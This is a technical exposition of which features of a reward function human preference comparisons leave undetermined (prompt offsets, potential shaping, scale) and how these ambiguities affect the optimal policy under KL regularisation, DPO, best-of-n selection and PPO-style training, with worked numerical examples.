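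For example, suppose that two answers to a question about France score 3 and 2, and two poems written for another prompt score 1 and −1. Both answers score higher than both poems. Adding 10 to each poem's score gives 11 and 9, which reverses that order. But with either set of scores, people prefer the better answer 73% of the time and the better poem 88% of the time.

Once people have compared all the responses to a prompt, only the prompt offset remains undetermined. As with whole trajectories, the choice probabilities determine every score relative to one reference response, so only the reference's own score is unknown.

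Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give the same formula and point out that the offset also does not affect pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality. Developers who test a model on held-out comparisons within prompts therefore cannot tell whether its offsets are sensible. The normalising constant in InstructGPT does not determine the offsets either, because it shifts the scores for all prompts by the same amount.

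In a chat, the prompt is the whole conversation so far, so each turn has its own offset. If a chatbot's third reply scores higher than its second, the comparisons give no evidence that the third is better.

A real network cannot choose its offsets one by one, because the same weights produce the scores for every prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and response:

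r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y).

A comparison then depends only on η · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]. A feature that records whether the prompt is about medicine has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence about its weight, which moves the scores for all medical prompts up or down together. In practice developers train the lower layers too, and many features mix the prompt with the response, so these shared offsets change during training as a side effect of fitting the score gaps between responses. The offsets might come to reflect something real, such as how good the responses to a prompt tend to be, but that would not lower the loss.

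### The comparison graph

In the argument about the prompt offset, we assumed that people compare all the responses to a prompt with each other. If they compare only some pairs, we can represent the comparisons as a graph. Each node is a response together with its prompt, so "Yes" in reply to two different questions counts as two nodes. An edge joins two nodes if people have compared them. For now, we assume they have compared each joined pair often enough to reveal the exact choice probability.

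Each edge determines the gap between two scores, and gaps add up along a path. If A is 1 point above B and B is 2 points above C, then A is 3 points above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. The comparisons therefore determine every gap within a connected component, which is a set of nodes linked to each other by paths and to no other node. They don't determine the gap between scores in different components, because adding a constant to every score in one component doesn't change the gap on any edge. With n responses in m components, the comparisons determine n − m independent gaps and leave m constants free, one for each component.

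In InstructGPT's data, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives a comparison for every pair. The responses to each prompt therefore form one connected component, and about 33,000 prompts leave about 33,000 free constants. In theory most of the comparisons are unnecessary, since three are enough to connect four responses and eight are enough to connect nine. With real data, the extra comparisons reduce the error in the estimated gaps between scores. They also make it possible to test the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the gaps around any closed loop to sum to zero. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.73, the gaps would sum to about 3, and no set of scores could fit those preferences.

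A single prompt can also contain more than one component. Suppose labellers compare response A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and C scores 1 point higher than D, then scores of 2, 1, 12 and 11 for A, B, C and D fit the data, and so do 2, 1, −8 and −9. The comparisons therefore do not show which response is best. One comparison between B and C would settle this. Similarly, comparing responses to two different prompts would join their components, which is one way to fix the offset between them.

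Theorem 3.9 assumes the opposite extreme, in which people compare every possible trajectory with every other, regardless of starting state. The whole graph is then one component with one free constant.

Some methods collect more than the choice itself, but extra information about gaps doesn't help determine the offsets. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of preference strength, such as how quickly a person answers, since fast answers often indicate strong preferences. It sorts comparisons by such a signal, for instance separately for each labeller because some people are faster than others, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

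A ranking of this kind can show that a preference about one prompt is stronger than a preference about another. But the loss depends on the reward model only through the gap between its scores for the two responses in each comparison. Adding 10 to the scores of both poems changes neither the gap between them nor that gap's place in the ranking, so each component still has a free constant.

### Rewards for each token

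So far each response has had one score. A model that assigns a reward to each token also has the prompt offset, and the comparisons don't determine how it divides a total among the tokens.

Write s for the prompt and the tokens so far, a for the next token, and s′ for the longer text that results. Let gamma be 1, as it usually is for language models, and suppose that people compare all finished responses to each prompt, but never responses to different prompts. Then two token rewards r and r′ give the same choice probabilities exactly when

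r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ that is zero at the end of every finished response. At the prompts and at all unfinished texts, Φ can take any values.

For example, the question "What is the capital of France?" might have two responses, "Paris" and "Probably Paris". Each word is one token, and each response ends with an end-of-text token. The original reward is zero on every token except the last, where it is 3 for "Paris" and 2 for "Probably Paris". We can set Φ to 5 at the prompt, 1 after "Paris", −2 after "Probably" and 4 after "Probably Paris".

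| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 + 1 − 5 = −4 | −4 |
| End of text | 3 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **First response, total** | **3** | **−2** | **−5** |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 − 2 − 5 = −7 | −7 |
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | +6 |
| End of text | 2 | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 | −4 |
| **Second response, total** | **2** | **−3** | **−5** |

The individual rewards look nothing like the originals, but both totals fall by 5 and people still prefer the first response with probability 0.731.

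This works for any Φ, which proves one direction. The added terms telescope here too, so every response to a prompt x loses the same amount, Φ(x).

For the other direction, suppose that r and r′ give the same choice probabilities. Let d(s, a) = r′(s, a) − r(s, a) be the change in each token's reward. Equal probabilities mean that the gap in total reward between any two responses to x is the same under r and r′, so d must add up to the same number along every response to x. This number, c(x), is the prompt offset.

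Now let D(s) be the sum of the changes from the prompt up to the text s, with D(x) = 0, and define

Φ(s) = D(s) − c(x).

This gives each text exactly one value, because only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to it. (If one prompt could also be the beginning of a response to another, the same text might belong to both. Chat formats avoid this by marking where the prompt ends.) Adding token a to s increases D by d(s, a), so

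Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = D(s′) − D(s) = d(s, a).

At the end of a response, D equals c(x), so Φ is zero there, as the definition of potential shaping requires. The change from r to r′ is therefore potential shaping.

In the table, the changes along the first response are −4 and −1, and c(x) is −5. So Φ is 0 + 5 = 5 at the prompt, −4 + 5 = 1 after "Paris" and −5 + 5 = 0 at the end. The changes along the second response give Φ values of 5, −2, 4 and 0.

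The proof uses the comparisons only to show that Φ is zero at the end of every response. Without that condition, any change to the token rewards could be written as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because texts form a tree and D exists for any change. For example, suppose we raise only the last reward of "Paris" by 1. The gap between the responses grows from 1 to 2, people prefer "Paris" 88% of the time instead of 73%, and no Φ can be zero at the end of both responses.

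The two responses contain five token rewards, and Φ is free at four texts, so the comparison determines only one number, the gap between the totals. Two 200-token responses with different first tokens contain 400 token rewards, and comparing them also determines only one number, leaving 399 free. Each additional response compared for the same prompt adds one determined number, but each new unfinished text adds a free one.

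### How this differs from clips and from k-initial shaping

In text generation, the starting states are the prompts. If labellers also compared responses to different prompts, such as an answer about France and a poem, the k-initial condition of Theorem 3.9 would require Φ to have the same value at every prompt. Because labellers don't make such comparisons, Φ may differ from prompt to prompt, and the prompt offset is the negative of Φ at that prompt.

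Which changes to the reward go undetected depends on whether the comparisons are between clips or finished responses. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect choices between clips of equal length, but it does affect choices between a long response and a short one. Potential shaping usually changes the difference in reward between two clips, but never the difference between two finished responses to the same prompt.

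Labellers could in principle remove most of the freedom in token rewards by comparing unfinished responses with finished ones. The total reward of an unfinished response changes by Φ(s) − Φ(x) and that of a finished one by −Φ(x), so the labellers' choices would stay the same only if Φ(s) were zero. The prompt offset would remain as a constant added to the reward of every possible first token. As with clips, this works only if labellers judge an unfinished response by the reward it has accumulated so far and not by how it seems likely to turn out.

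### Token rewards inside a language model

The same equivalence is important in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. It treats the policy itself as a reward model, in which the reward of a token is

β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

A token gets a positive reward if the trained policy π makes it more likely than the reference policy π_ref does. DPO adjusts π until these rewards, summed over each response, predict people's choices.

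Rafailov and colleagues ask whether this restricts the rewards that the method can represent. They define two token rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping with gamma at 1. They then show that if π is the best policy for a reward r under the KL penalty,

β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the optimal value of s, the most a policy can expect to gain from that text onwards, counting rewards and penalties. V is zero once the response is finished, so the right-hand side is r after potential shaping with V as the potential.

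The policy's token rewards, summed over a response, equal the return under r, minus V(x). Two responses to the same prompt share the same V(x), so it cancels when labellers compare them. DPO's loss relies on this cancellation, which Rafailov and colleagues state requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end. If the prompts differed, the difference between their values would remain, and the loss would have to include it.

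By their Theorem 1, every token reward is equivalent to a reward in this form given by some policy, so DPO loses no generality by using it. By the converse proved above, two token rewards that agree on all choices within prompts are always equivalent under shaping. For a given β and reference policy, each group of equivalent rewards has exactly one member in DPO's form. In that form V is zero at every text, and shaping by Φ lowers V by Φ, so any further shaping would make V non-zero somewhere.

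The two answers about France show which member this is. Let β be 1, and suppose that the reference policy begins with "Paris" or "Probably" with probability ½ each and then has only one way to continue. V is 3 after "Paris", 2 after "Probably", and log(½e³ + ½e²) = 2.62 at the prompt. The best policy begins with "Paris" with probability 0.731. Its token rewards are 0.38 for beginning with "Paris", −0.62 for beginning with "Probably", and zero for every later token. The two answers' total rewards still differ by 1, but DPO's form assigns all the reward to the first token, where the policy has its only choice, whereas the original rewards assigned it all to the last.

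A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also note that adding the same amount to every logit at one text does not change the probabilities. If one reads the logits as estimates of future reward, the shift implies different but equivalent token rewards, and the amount added corresponds to Φ at that text.

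They then looked at whether DPO learns which tokens make a response good or bad, even though people judge only whole responses. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, a post described an offer of an entry-level job paying 38k. They altered a correct summary to say that the job was a management position paying 250k. The model's token rewards picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere.

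This is compatible with the equivalence, even though a reward given entirely on the last token would fit the same comparisons. DPO's token rewards measure how much each token improves or worsens the prospects of the whole response, which is r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term and subtracts it from the change in value, so the total is the same for all equivalent rewards. Writing "250k" lowers the prospects of the summary even if the penalty comes only at the end. For a given β and reference policy, comparisons can therefore reveal where a response went wrong, but not how much reward each token received. Rafailov and colleagues present the example as a qualitative result and call for larger studies.

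### Models that score only whole responses

Most reward models take a prompt and a finished response and output one number. The comparisons leave undetermined a constant that can be added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. There is no similar ambiguity in how credit is divided among tokens, because these models don't score individual tokens.

The token-level result gives the same answer. If we treat the score as a token reward that is zero everywhere except on the last token, potential shaping preserves that form only when Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is zero at every earlier step. Φ therefore keeps its prompt value, Φ(x), until the response ends, where it becomes zero. This changes the last token's reward by −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt, so there is one free number for each prompt instead of one for each unfinished text.

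In the example, only Φ at the prompt remains free. Setting it to 5 also makes Φ 5 after "Paris", after "Probably" and after "Probably Paris", and lowers the two scores from 3 and 2 to −2 and −3. Developers who then train the policy token by token and give this score at the last token are choosing that placement themselves, because the comparisons would fit equally well if the score were given earlier.

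## Which ambiguities change the best policy

Comparisons leave the prompt offset and potential shaping undetermined. This does harm only if training on different reward functions that fit the comparisons would produce different policies. To isolate that question, we assume for now that the optimiser always finds the exact optimum of the reward function it receives.

### What a policy tolerates

Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every trajectory that starts in s₀. A policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best. This holds even if Φ differs between starting states, so the prompt offset doesn't change the ranking either.

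Positive scaling also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by the same positive number. When transitions are random, rewards can also change without affecting the ranking if the expected reward for each action in each state stays the same. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and earns 0 on reaching X and 2 on reaching Y, for an expected reward of 1. Rewards of 1 and 1, or −99 and 101, have the same expectation, so each policy's average return is unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after the next state S′.

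Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution (Theorem 2.6). The ranking narrows down the reward function this much because a policy that picks randomly between two actions works like one of the lotteries described earlier.

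Someone who only wants the best policy can tolerate much more. If an agent chooses once among actions that earn 1, 2 and 3, rewards of 2.9, −50 and 3 give the same best action. Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues describes this freedom exactly. Pick any function Ψ to serve as the new value of each state, then choose new rewards R₂ such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. The optimal actions then still achieve the full value of each state, and all other actions fall short by any amount one likes.

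These extra changes have to be tailored to the original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that if a term leaves the best policies unchanged whatever reward it is added to, it also leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. This is because every policy is optimal under a reward of zero. Every policy must still be optimal once the term is added, so the term gives them all the same expected return and cannot change their ranking under any other reward.

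Fewer changes to the reward preserve an entropy-regularised policy, which maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Such a policy takes better actions more often without ruling out the others. By Theorem 3.3, the only reward changes that preserve it are potential shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two. Scaling changes the policy because doubling every reward while keeping the bonus fixed makes it less random. The theorem also applies to Boltzmann-rational policies, which choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value.

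| Change to the reward | Do noisy comparisons of whole trajectories detect it? | Best policies | Ranking of all policies | Entropy-regularised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, same Φ at every start | No | Same | Same | Same |
| Shaping, Φ differs between starts | Only across different starts | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling | Only if the noise level is known | Same | Same | Can change |
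| S′-redistribution among possible next states | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
| Lowering the reward of an action that is never optimal | Yes | Same | Can change | Can change |

Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave only k-initial shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined (Theorem 3.9). The shaping is harmless in all three uses, and no policy collects rewards on unreachable transitions. With unlimited data and a known noise level, the learner therefore learns the right behaviour. Skalse and colleagues conclude more broadly that the ambiguity of most data sources is not a problem if the aim is to compute an optimal policy and deploy it in the same environment.

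Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step, and that constant can change the best policy when episodes can end at different times. Suppose an agent can finish in one step and earn 1, or take three steps that earn 0, 0 and 2. Without discounting, the longer route is better by 1. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward makes the totals 0 and −1, so the shorter route is now better, yet no comparison between equal-length clips would change.

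The restriction to one environment also matters. In the example with X and Y, suppose the agent moves to an environment where the same action leads to Y 90% of the time. The three pairs of rewards that used to be equivalent now have expected values of 1.8, 1 and 81. Theorem 4.2 generalises this result. If a data source cannot detect S′-redistribution, the expected rewards in the new environment could be anything wherever the transition probabilities change. This affects rewards inferred from a demonstrator's policy. Comparisons of trajectories work better because people see whether the agent reached X or Y and can judge each outcome. But they don't help when the new environment allows transitions that were impossible before.

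### Solving the KL-regularised objective

For language models, developers usually maximise the KL-regularised objective, whose optimum has a simple formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses y. The best policy starts from the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1.

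Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, gives a short proof. For one prompt, the objective of any policy q is

E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β · E_q[ log( π_ref · exp(r/β) / q ) ].

The formula for π* says that π_ref · exp(r/β) equals Z(x) · π*, and substituting this gives

β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on q. The divergence is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. It achieves the value β log Z(x).

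Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference policy. A scores 0, B scores 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying B's reference probability by exp(2) = 7.39 gives 1.48, while A's stays at 0.8. Dividing 1.48 by the sum of the two, 2.28, gives B a probability of 0.649.

If the scores are instead 10 and 11, both factors and Z(x) are exp(20) times larger, so B's probability is still 0.649. In general, a prompt offset c(x) multiplies every numerator and the normalising constant Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. The offset can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z(x).

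The converse is also true. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Suppose the reference policy gives every response some probability. If two reward functions have the same best policy for the same β and reference policy, the first term on the right is the same for both, so they can differ only in the second term, which is a prompt offset. Adding a prompt offset is therefore the only change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of all the responses to each prompt also determine the reward up to a prompt offset. Skalse and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in this setting, where the comparisons contain just enough information to determine the best policy.

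### Direct preference optimisation

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because comparisons and the best policy determine each other. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. In Lemma 1, they state that equivalent reward functions give the same choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model and under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several responses. In Lemma 2, they state that equivalent reward functions have the same best policy under the KL penalty.

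Because any member of a class leads to the same policy, developers are free to choose the one that is easiest to work with, and DPO chooses the one for which Z(x) is 1 at every prompt. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function gives this member, and by the formula above it equals

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

In the example with A and B, β log Z(x) is 0.412, so the scores of 0 and 1 become −0.412 and 0.588. Scores of 10 and 11 become the same two numbers. As with token rewards, every equivalence class has a member in this form under mild assumptions (Theorem 1).

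Putting this expression into the usual loss for reward models gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The constant Z(x) cancels, which avoids the heavy computation needed to estimate a sum over every possible response. If people prefer B to A with probability 0.731, the loss is lowest when the policy gives B a probability of 0.649. Fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-regularised objective gives the same answer.

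Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO at its best setting. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO's log-ratio as a score to train models to write programs that must pass several tests. It ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. As in DPO, any term that depends only on the prompt cancels from both the ranking probabilities and the best policy.

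### Shaping the reward of each token

If the reward arrives token by token, the comparisons leave a free potential at every unfinished text. To show that the best policy tolerates this too, add the reference policy to the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s).

The KL penalty is the average of β log π − β log π_ref, summed over tokens. Once the second part belongs to the reward, what remains of the penalty is −β log π, which is β times an entropy bonus. The KL-regularised problem with reward r is therefore an entropy-regularised problem with reward r̃. *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out the resulting equations. For each text s and next token a,

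Q(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + V(s′) and V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

where the sum runs over all next tokens and V is zero once the response is finished. The best policy picks token a with probability exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

Shaping r by Φ also adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to r̃, because the reference term stays the same. At the last token, Φ(s′) and V(s′) are both zero, so Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every possible token, and V(s) falls by Φ(s) too. One token earlier, the added Φ(s′) cancels the fall in V(s′), which again leaves Q(s, a) lower by Φ(s). The same argument applies at each earlier token back to the prompt, so Q(s, a) and V(s) fall by the same amount at every s. Their difference therefore doesn't change, and neither does any token probability.

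In the earlier example about the capital of France, the shaped reward is −4 for starting with "Paris" and −7 for starting with "Probably", but the best policy still starts with "Paris" 73.1% of the time. A policy based only on the next token's reward would be very different under the two reward functions, but an exact optimiser also accounts for later rewards.

Theorem 3.3 gives the same result for endless trajectories with discounting. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) uses these equations to show that any language model is the best policy for some token reward, with its logits as the Q-values.

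### Scale does not cancel

Return to responses A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. B scores 1 point more than A, and with β at 0.5 its probability is 0.649. Doubling both scores makes the gap 2, so B's reference probability is multiplied by exp(4) = 54.6 instead of 7.39 and its final probability becomes 0.932. If β also doubles to 1, the factor is exp(2) again and the probability returns to 0.649. Only the ratio of the score gap to β matters:

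π*(B|x) / π*(A|x) = ( π_ref(B|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) · exp( (r(x, B) − r(x, A)) / β ).

Comparisons determine the reward scale only relative to an assumed noise level, so a wrong assumption can change the policy. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and people choose more consistently than the standard formula assumes, with λ = 2 instead of 1. They choose B 88.1% of the time, so a reward model trained with λ = 1 learns a gap of 2. With β = 0.5, the trained policy chooses B with probability 0.932 instead of the correct 0.649.

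This is less worrying in practice because developers usually choose β by trying several values and looking at the results, rather than deriving it from human preferences. If every learned reward gap is twice as large as it should be, a developer who tunes β this way will settle on a value twice as large as they otherwise would and get the same policy.

Instead of fixing β, developers can limit the policy's divergence from the reference policy. In the example, with a limit of about 0.47, the best policy gives B a probability of 0.649 whether the gap is 1 or 2, because the limit sets how far the policy moves and the reward affects only the direction. An error in the reward's overall scale therefore changes the best policy only if developers fix β in advance.

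### An unknown link between gap and choice

The curve assumed to turn reward gaps into choice probabilities may be wrong in shape as well as scale. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) treats this curve, which statisticians call the link, as unknown. The paper still assumes that people choose according to the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) and that a larger gap never makes them less likely to choose y₁, but the link can otherwise have any shape. The goal is to find the policy with the highest reward within a fixed divergence limit.

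By the formula for the best policy, the reward gap between two responses equals β times the gap between their log-ratios log(π*/π_ref). The choice probability is therefore some unknown increasing function, called the link, of the gap in log-ratios. β is also unknown, but it is a constant, so the link can absorb it. Kallus can then search for a policy and a link that together best predict the choices from the log-ratios.

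Comparisons of three or more responses to the same prompt reveal the relative sizes of the gaps, because gaps must add up. Without such comparisons, only the order of the gaps could be recovered, since a flexible link can undo any increasing transformation of them. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, those two gaps are equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. How often people choose A over C therefore shows what the link does at twice the gap. A logistic link predicts 94.1%, and a cumulative normal curve predicts 95.4%. Kallus proves that, with enough varied responses, the only transformation that keeps all the gaps consistent is multiplication by a constant (Theorem 3). The divergence limit then fixes that constant. Separating the two curves in this example would take over a thousand answers about A and C alone, so the result relies on pooling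 evidence from many prompts.

Kallus develops three learning methods. PSPO fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy. OSPO estimates the link by a separate regression and limits how much errors in that regression affect the policy. RSPO ranks pairs against each other without estimating a link, so that pairs on which people choose more reliably get larger gaps between their two options.

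In simulations with ten possible responses per prompt and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the link from logistic to one that is nearly flat for small reward gaps, so people choose almost at random between responses with similar rewards. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the link moved away from that shape, DPO's average reward fell, PSPO's stayed roughly level, and OSPO did best throughout.

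A test with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar pattern, though with only four runs per method. The preferences came from another reward model, so the test shows what happens when the link is wrong but not how well the methods work with real people's preferences.

All of this depends on the same link applying to every comparison. Suppose labellers are more consistent about medical answers (λ = 2) than about poems (λ = 1), and the true gap is 1 in both cases. The learned gaps are then 2 and 1. With the reference probabilities used above and β at 0.5, the better medical answer gets a probability of 0.932 and the better poem 0.649. Raising β to 1 corrects the medical answer's probability to 0.649 but lowers the poem's to 0.405. No single β or divergence limit gives the right probability for both.

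Kallus discusses a weaker assumption that allows such differences. It holds that people pick the better response more than half the time, but how reliably they do so varies from pair to pair. We can then learn from their choices only which response in each pair is better. He doubts this is enough to determine the policy unless the reward has a very simple form, such as a weighted sum of known features.

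### When order is enough

Some decisions require only a ranking of the outcomes. If a system can produce any outcome with certainty, and there is no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the best policy produces the highest-ranked outcome, regardless of the size of the differences in reward.

When outcomes depend on chance, knowing their order isn't always enough to determine the best policy. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or an even chance of 0 or 1.5. The gamble is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent should take the sure reward. If the best outcome is worth 10 instead of 1.5, the gamble is worth 5 on average and the agent should take it. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so people who never made mistakes would give identical comparisons even though the best policy differs. This is why Skalse and colleagues exclude noiseless comparisons from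 their favourable conclusion.

Text generation involves no chance outside the policy, but the KL penalty makes the best policy itself random, so changing the scores can change that policy even if the responses keep the same ranking. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 3, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the scores are 1, 2 and 100, it gives the third response almost all the probability. Changing β can't make the second policy match the first. With evenly spaced scores, the ratio of the third response's probability to the second's always equals the ratio of the second's to the first's, but with scores of 1, 2 and 100 these ratios differ for every β.

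Best-of-n selection gives the same result under any change to the scores that keeps their order within each prompt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes the procedure as drawing n responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and returning the one with the highest score. In the example with A and B, B is returned whenever it appears among the n responses, which has probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 0.36 for two responses and 0.67 for five, whether B leads by 0.01 or by 100. Comparisons without noise would therefore be enough to train a reward model for this purpose.

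Best-of-n also ignores gap sizes when they matter, so it moves as far from the reference policy for a trivial improvement as for a large one. If B is better by only 0.01 and β is 0.5, the KL-regularised policy raises B's probability from 0.200 to 0.203, whereas best-of-five raises it to 0.67.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes the effect of n using only the order of the responses' scores. A response's rank is the share of reference responses that score below it. If there are no ties, the highest-scoring of n responses has an average rank of n/(n + 1), which is 0.83 for five responses and 0.99 for a hundred. A larger n only moves the selection closer to the top of the reward model's order. Whether this helps depends on how good the responses near the top actually are, whatever scale their scores are on.

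Best-of-n requires generating n responses for each query. In their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that it stopped improving at about 128 responses, and they considered generating that many impractical outside the laboratory. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* avoids this by training a policy to imitate the results of best-of-n. Its objective replaces each score with the response's rank among reference responses, so the trained policy, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores.

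### When a model cannot be best at everything

If any policy were possible, the best one could be found by optimizing each prompt separately. But a real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving its response to one may worsen its response to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that it rose steadily on some of them. Developers then have to choose among the models they can obtain, so they need to know how policies rank as well as which one is ideal.

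In the earlier example, the two answers about France score 3 and 2, and the two poems score 1 and −1. If both prompts are equally common, a model that gives the better answer and the worse poem averages 1, so it is worse than a second model that gives the worse answer and the better poem and averages 1.5. Adding 10 to both poems' scores raises the averages to 6 and 6.5, which keeps the second model ahead by 0.5. But if the better answer scored 30 instead of 3 and the poems kept their original scores, the first model would be ahead by 14.5 to 1.5, although the order within each prompt would not change.

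*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback can always select the most preferred available model. Data that record only which response is better do not show how much a gain on one prompt is worth compared with a loss on another. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model instead infer how large each gain or loss is from how often people disagree. They treat the choice between the poems as worth twice as much as the choice between the answers because people agree about the poems more often.

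Skalse and colleagues' favourable conclusion extends to models that have to make trade-offs only if disagreement between people means the same thing for every prompt. If people agree about two poems because one has an obvious spelling mistake, and disagree about two answers because the question is hard, the policy will give up accuracy on the hard question to fix the spelling.

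## How offset, scale and shaping affect training

The results on best policies assume an optimiser that finds the exact optimum. Real training takes a limited number of small steps and estimates each one from a sample of responses. Training the same language model on two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore produce different final policies.

### An offset adds noise

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. They draw responses from the current policy and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each sampled response contributes

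r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

its score times the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. The average of these contributions is the gradient of the expected score.

A prompt offset c(x) adds c(x) times the average of ∇ log π(y|x), and that average is zero:

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The last steps hold because the probabilities always sum to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the same proof token by token in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their proof covers any amount that doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next.

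The offset does change each sample's contribution to the gradient. The earlier responses A and B have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and scores 0 and 1. For the gradient of B's logit, sampling B contributes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and sampling A contributes nothing, so the average is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.32. If 100 is added to both scores, B contributes 101 × 0.8 = 80.8 and A contributes 100 × (−0.2) = −20. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation is 40.3, which is 126 times larger. An equally precise step would need nearly 16,000 times as many samples.

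The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average score, before multiplying. If the baseline is the exact average (0.2 in the first case and 100.2 in the second), the standard deviation is 0.24 in both cases. The difference between a score and its baseline is an estimate of the response's advantage.

### Normalising the scores

Early RLHF systems also set the level and spread of the rewards directly, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reset the rewards every 100,000 steps of play to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value found by trial and error. The paper describes deep reinforcement learning as "very sensitive to the reward scale".

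In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI used the reward model's logit as the reward for PPO. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted all the scores by a single constant, which leaves the prompt offsets unchanged.

Another common method standardises each batch of scores by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce gradient variance. If a batch mixes prompts, though, prompt offsets change the scale of the standardised scores. Suppose a batch contains the two answers about France, with scores of 3 and 2, and the two poems, with scores of 1 and −1. The standard deviation of all four is 1.48, so the gap between the answers becomes 0.68. Adding 10 to both poems' scores raises the standard deviation to 3.83 and shrinks the gap between the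 answers to 0.26. People's choices would be the same in both cases, but the policy now trains as if β were 2.6 times larger.

Normalising each prompt separately avoids this. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns image generators, kept a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt and compared this to using a learned baseline.

### PPO's learned baseline

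PPO usually gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the return from each point in the text onwards. For each sampled token, PPO multiplies the estimated advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio so that moving the policy too far in one update doesn't improve the objective further.

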